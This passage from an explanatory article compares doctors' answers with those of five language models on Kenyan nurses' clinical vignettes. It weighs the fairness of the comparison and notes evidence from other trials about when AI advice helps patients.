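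| Quality | Doctors | Five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Little critical information missing | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Little unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The differences are large, and even the weakest model did better than the doctors on both measures of harm. Before drawing its sample, the team had removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors from the larger set, which should have improved the doctors' average.

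The comparison was less fair to the doctors in other ways. More than half of the 51 doctors had under a year's experience, although the team says this reflects who advises nurses in many Kenyan clinics. They wrote by hand in a workshop and usually spent 10–15 minutes on each case. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines. A doctor who knows that the nurse can ring back may also leave out details that a rater then counts as missing.

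Even so, an answer that a specialist would mark down could be better than what the nurse would otherwise get. The NOHARM paper makes a similar argument, since every model tested carried less potential for severe harm than recommending nothing. A patient who faces a long wait for a specialist may be closer to having no recommendation than to having a specialist's answer the same day.

However, the help people would have without AI varies. Bean's control group had search engines and the NHS website, and did as well as or better than the people using chatbots. Penda's clinical officers had colleagues, audits and an established care system, which left less room for AI to help. The vignettes describe nurses asking for advice. A trial in clinics where nurses have no doctor to ask would test whether the models' large lead on the vignettes results in fewer patients being harmed.
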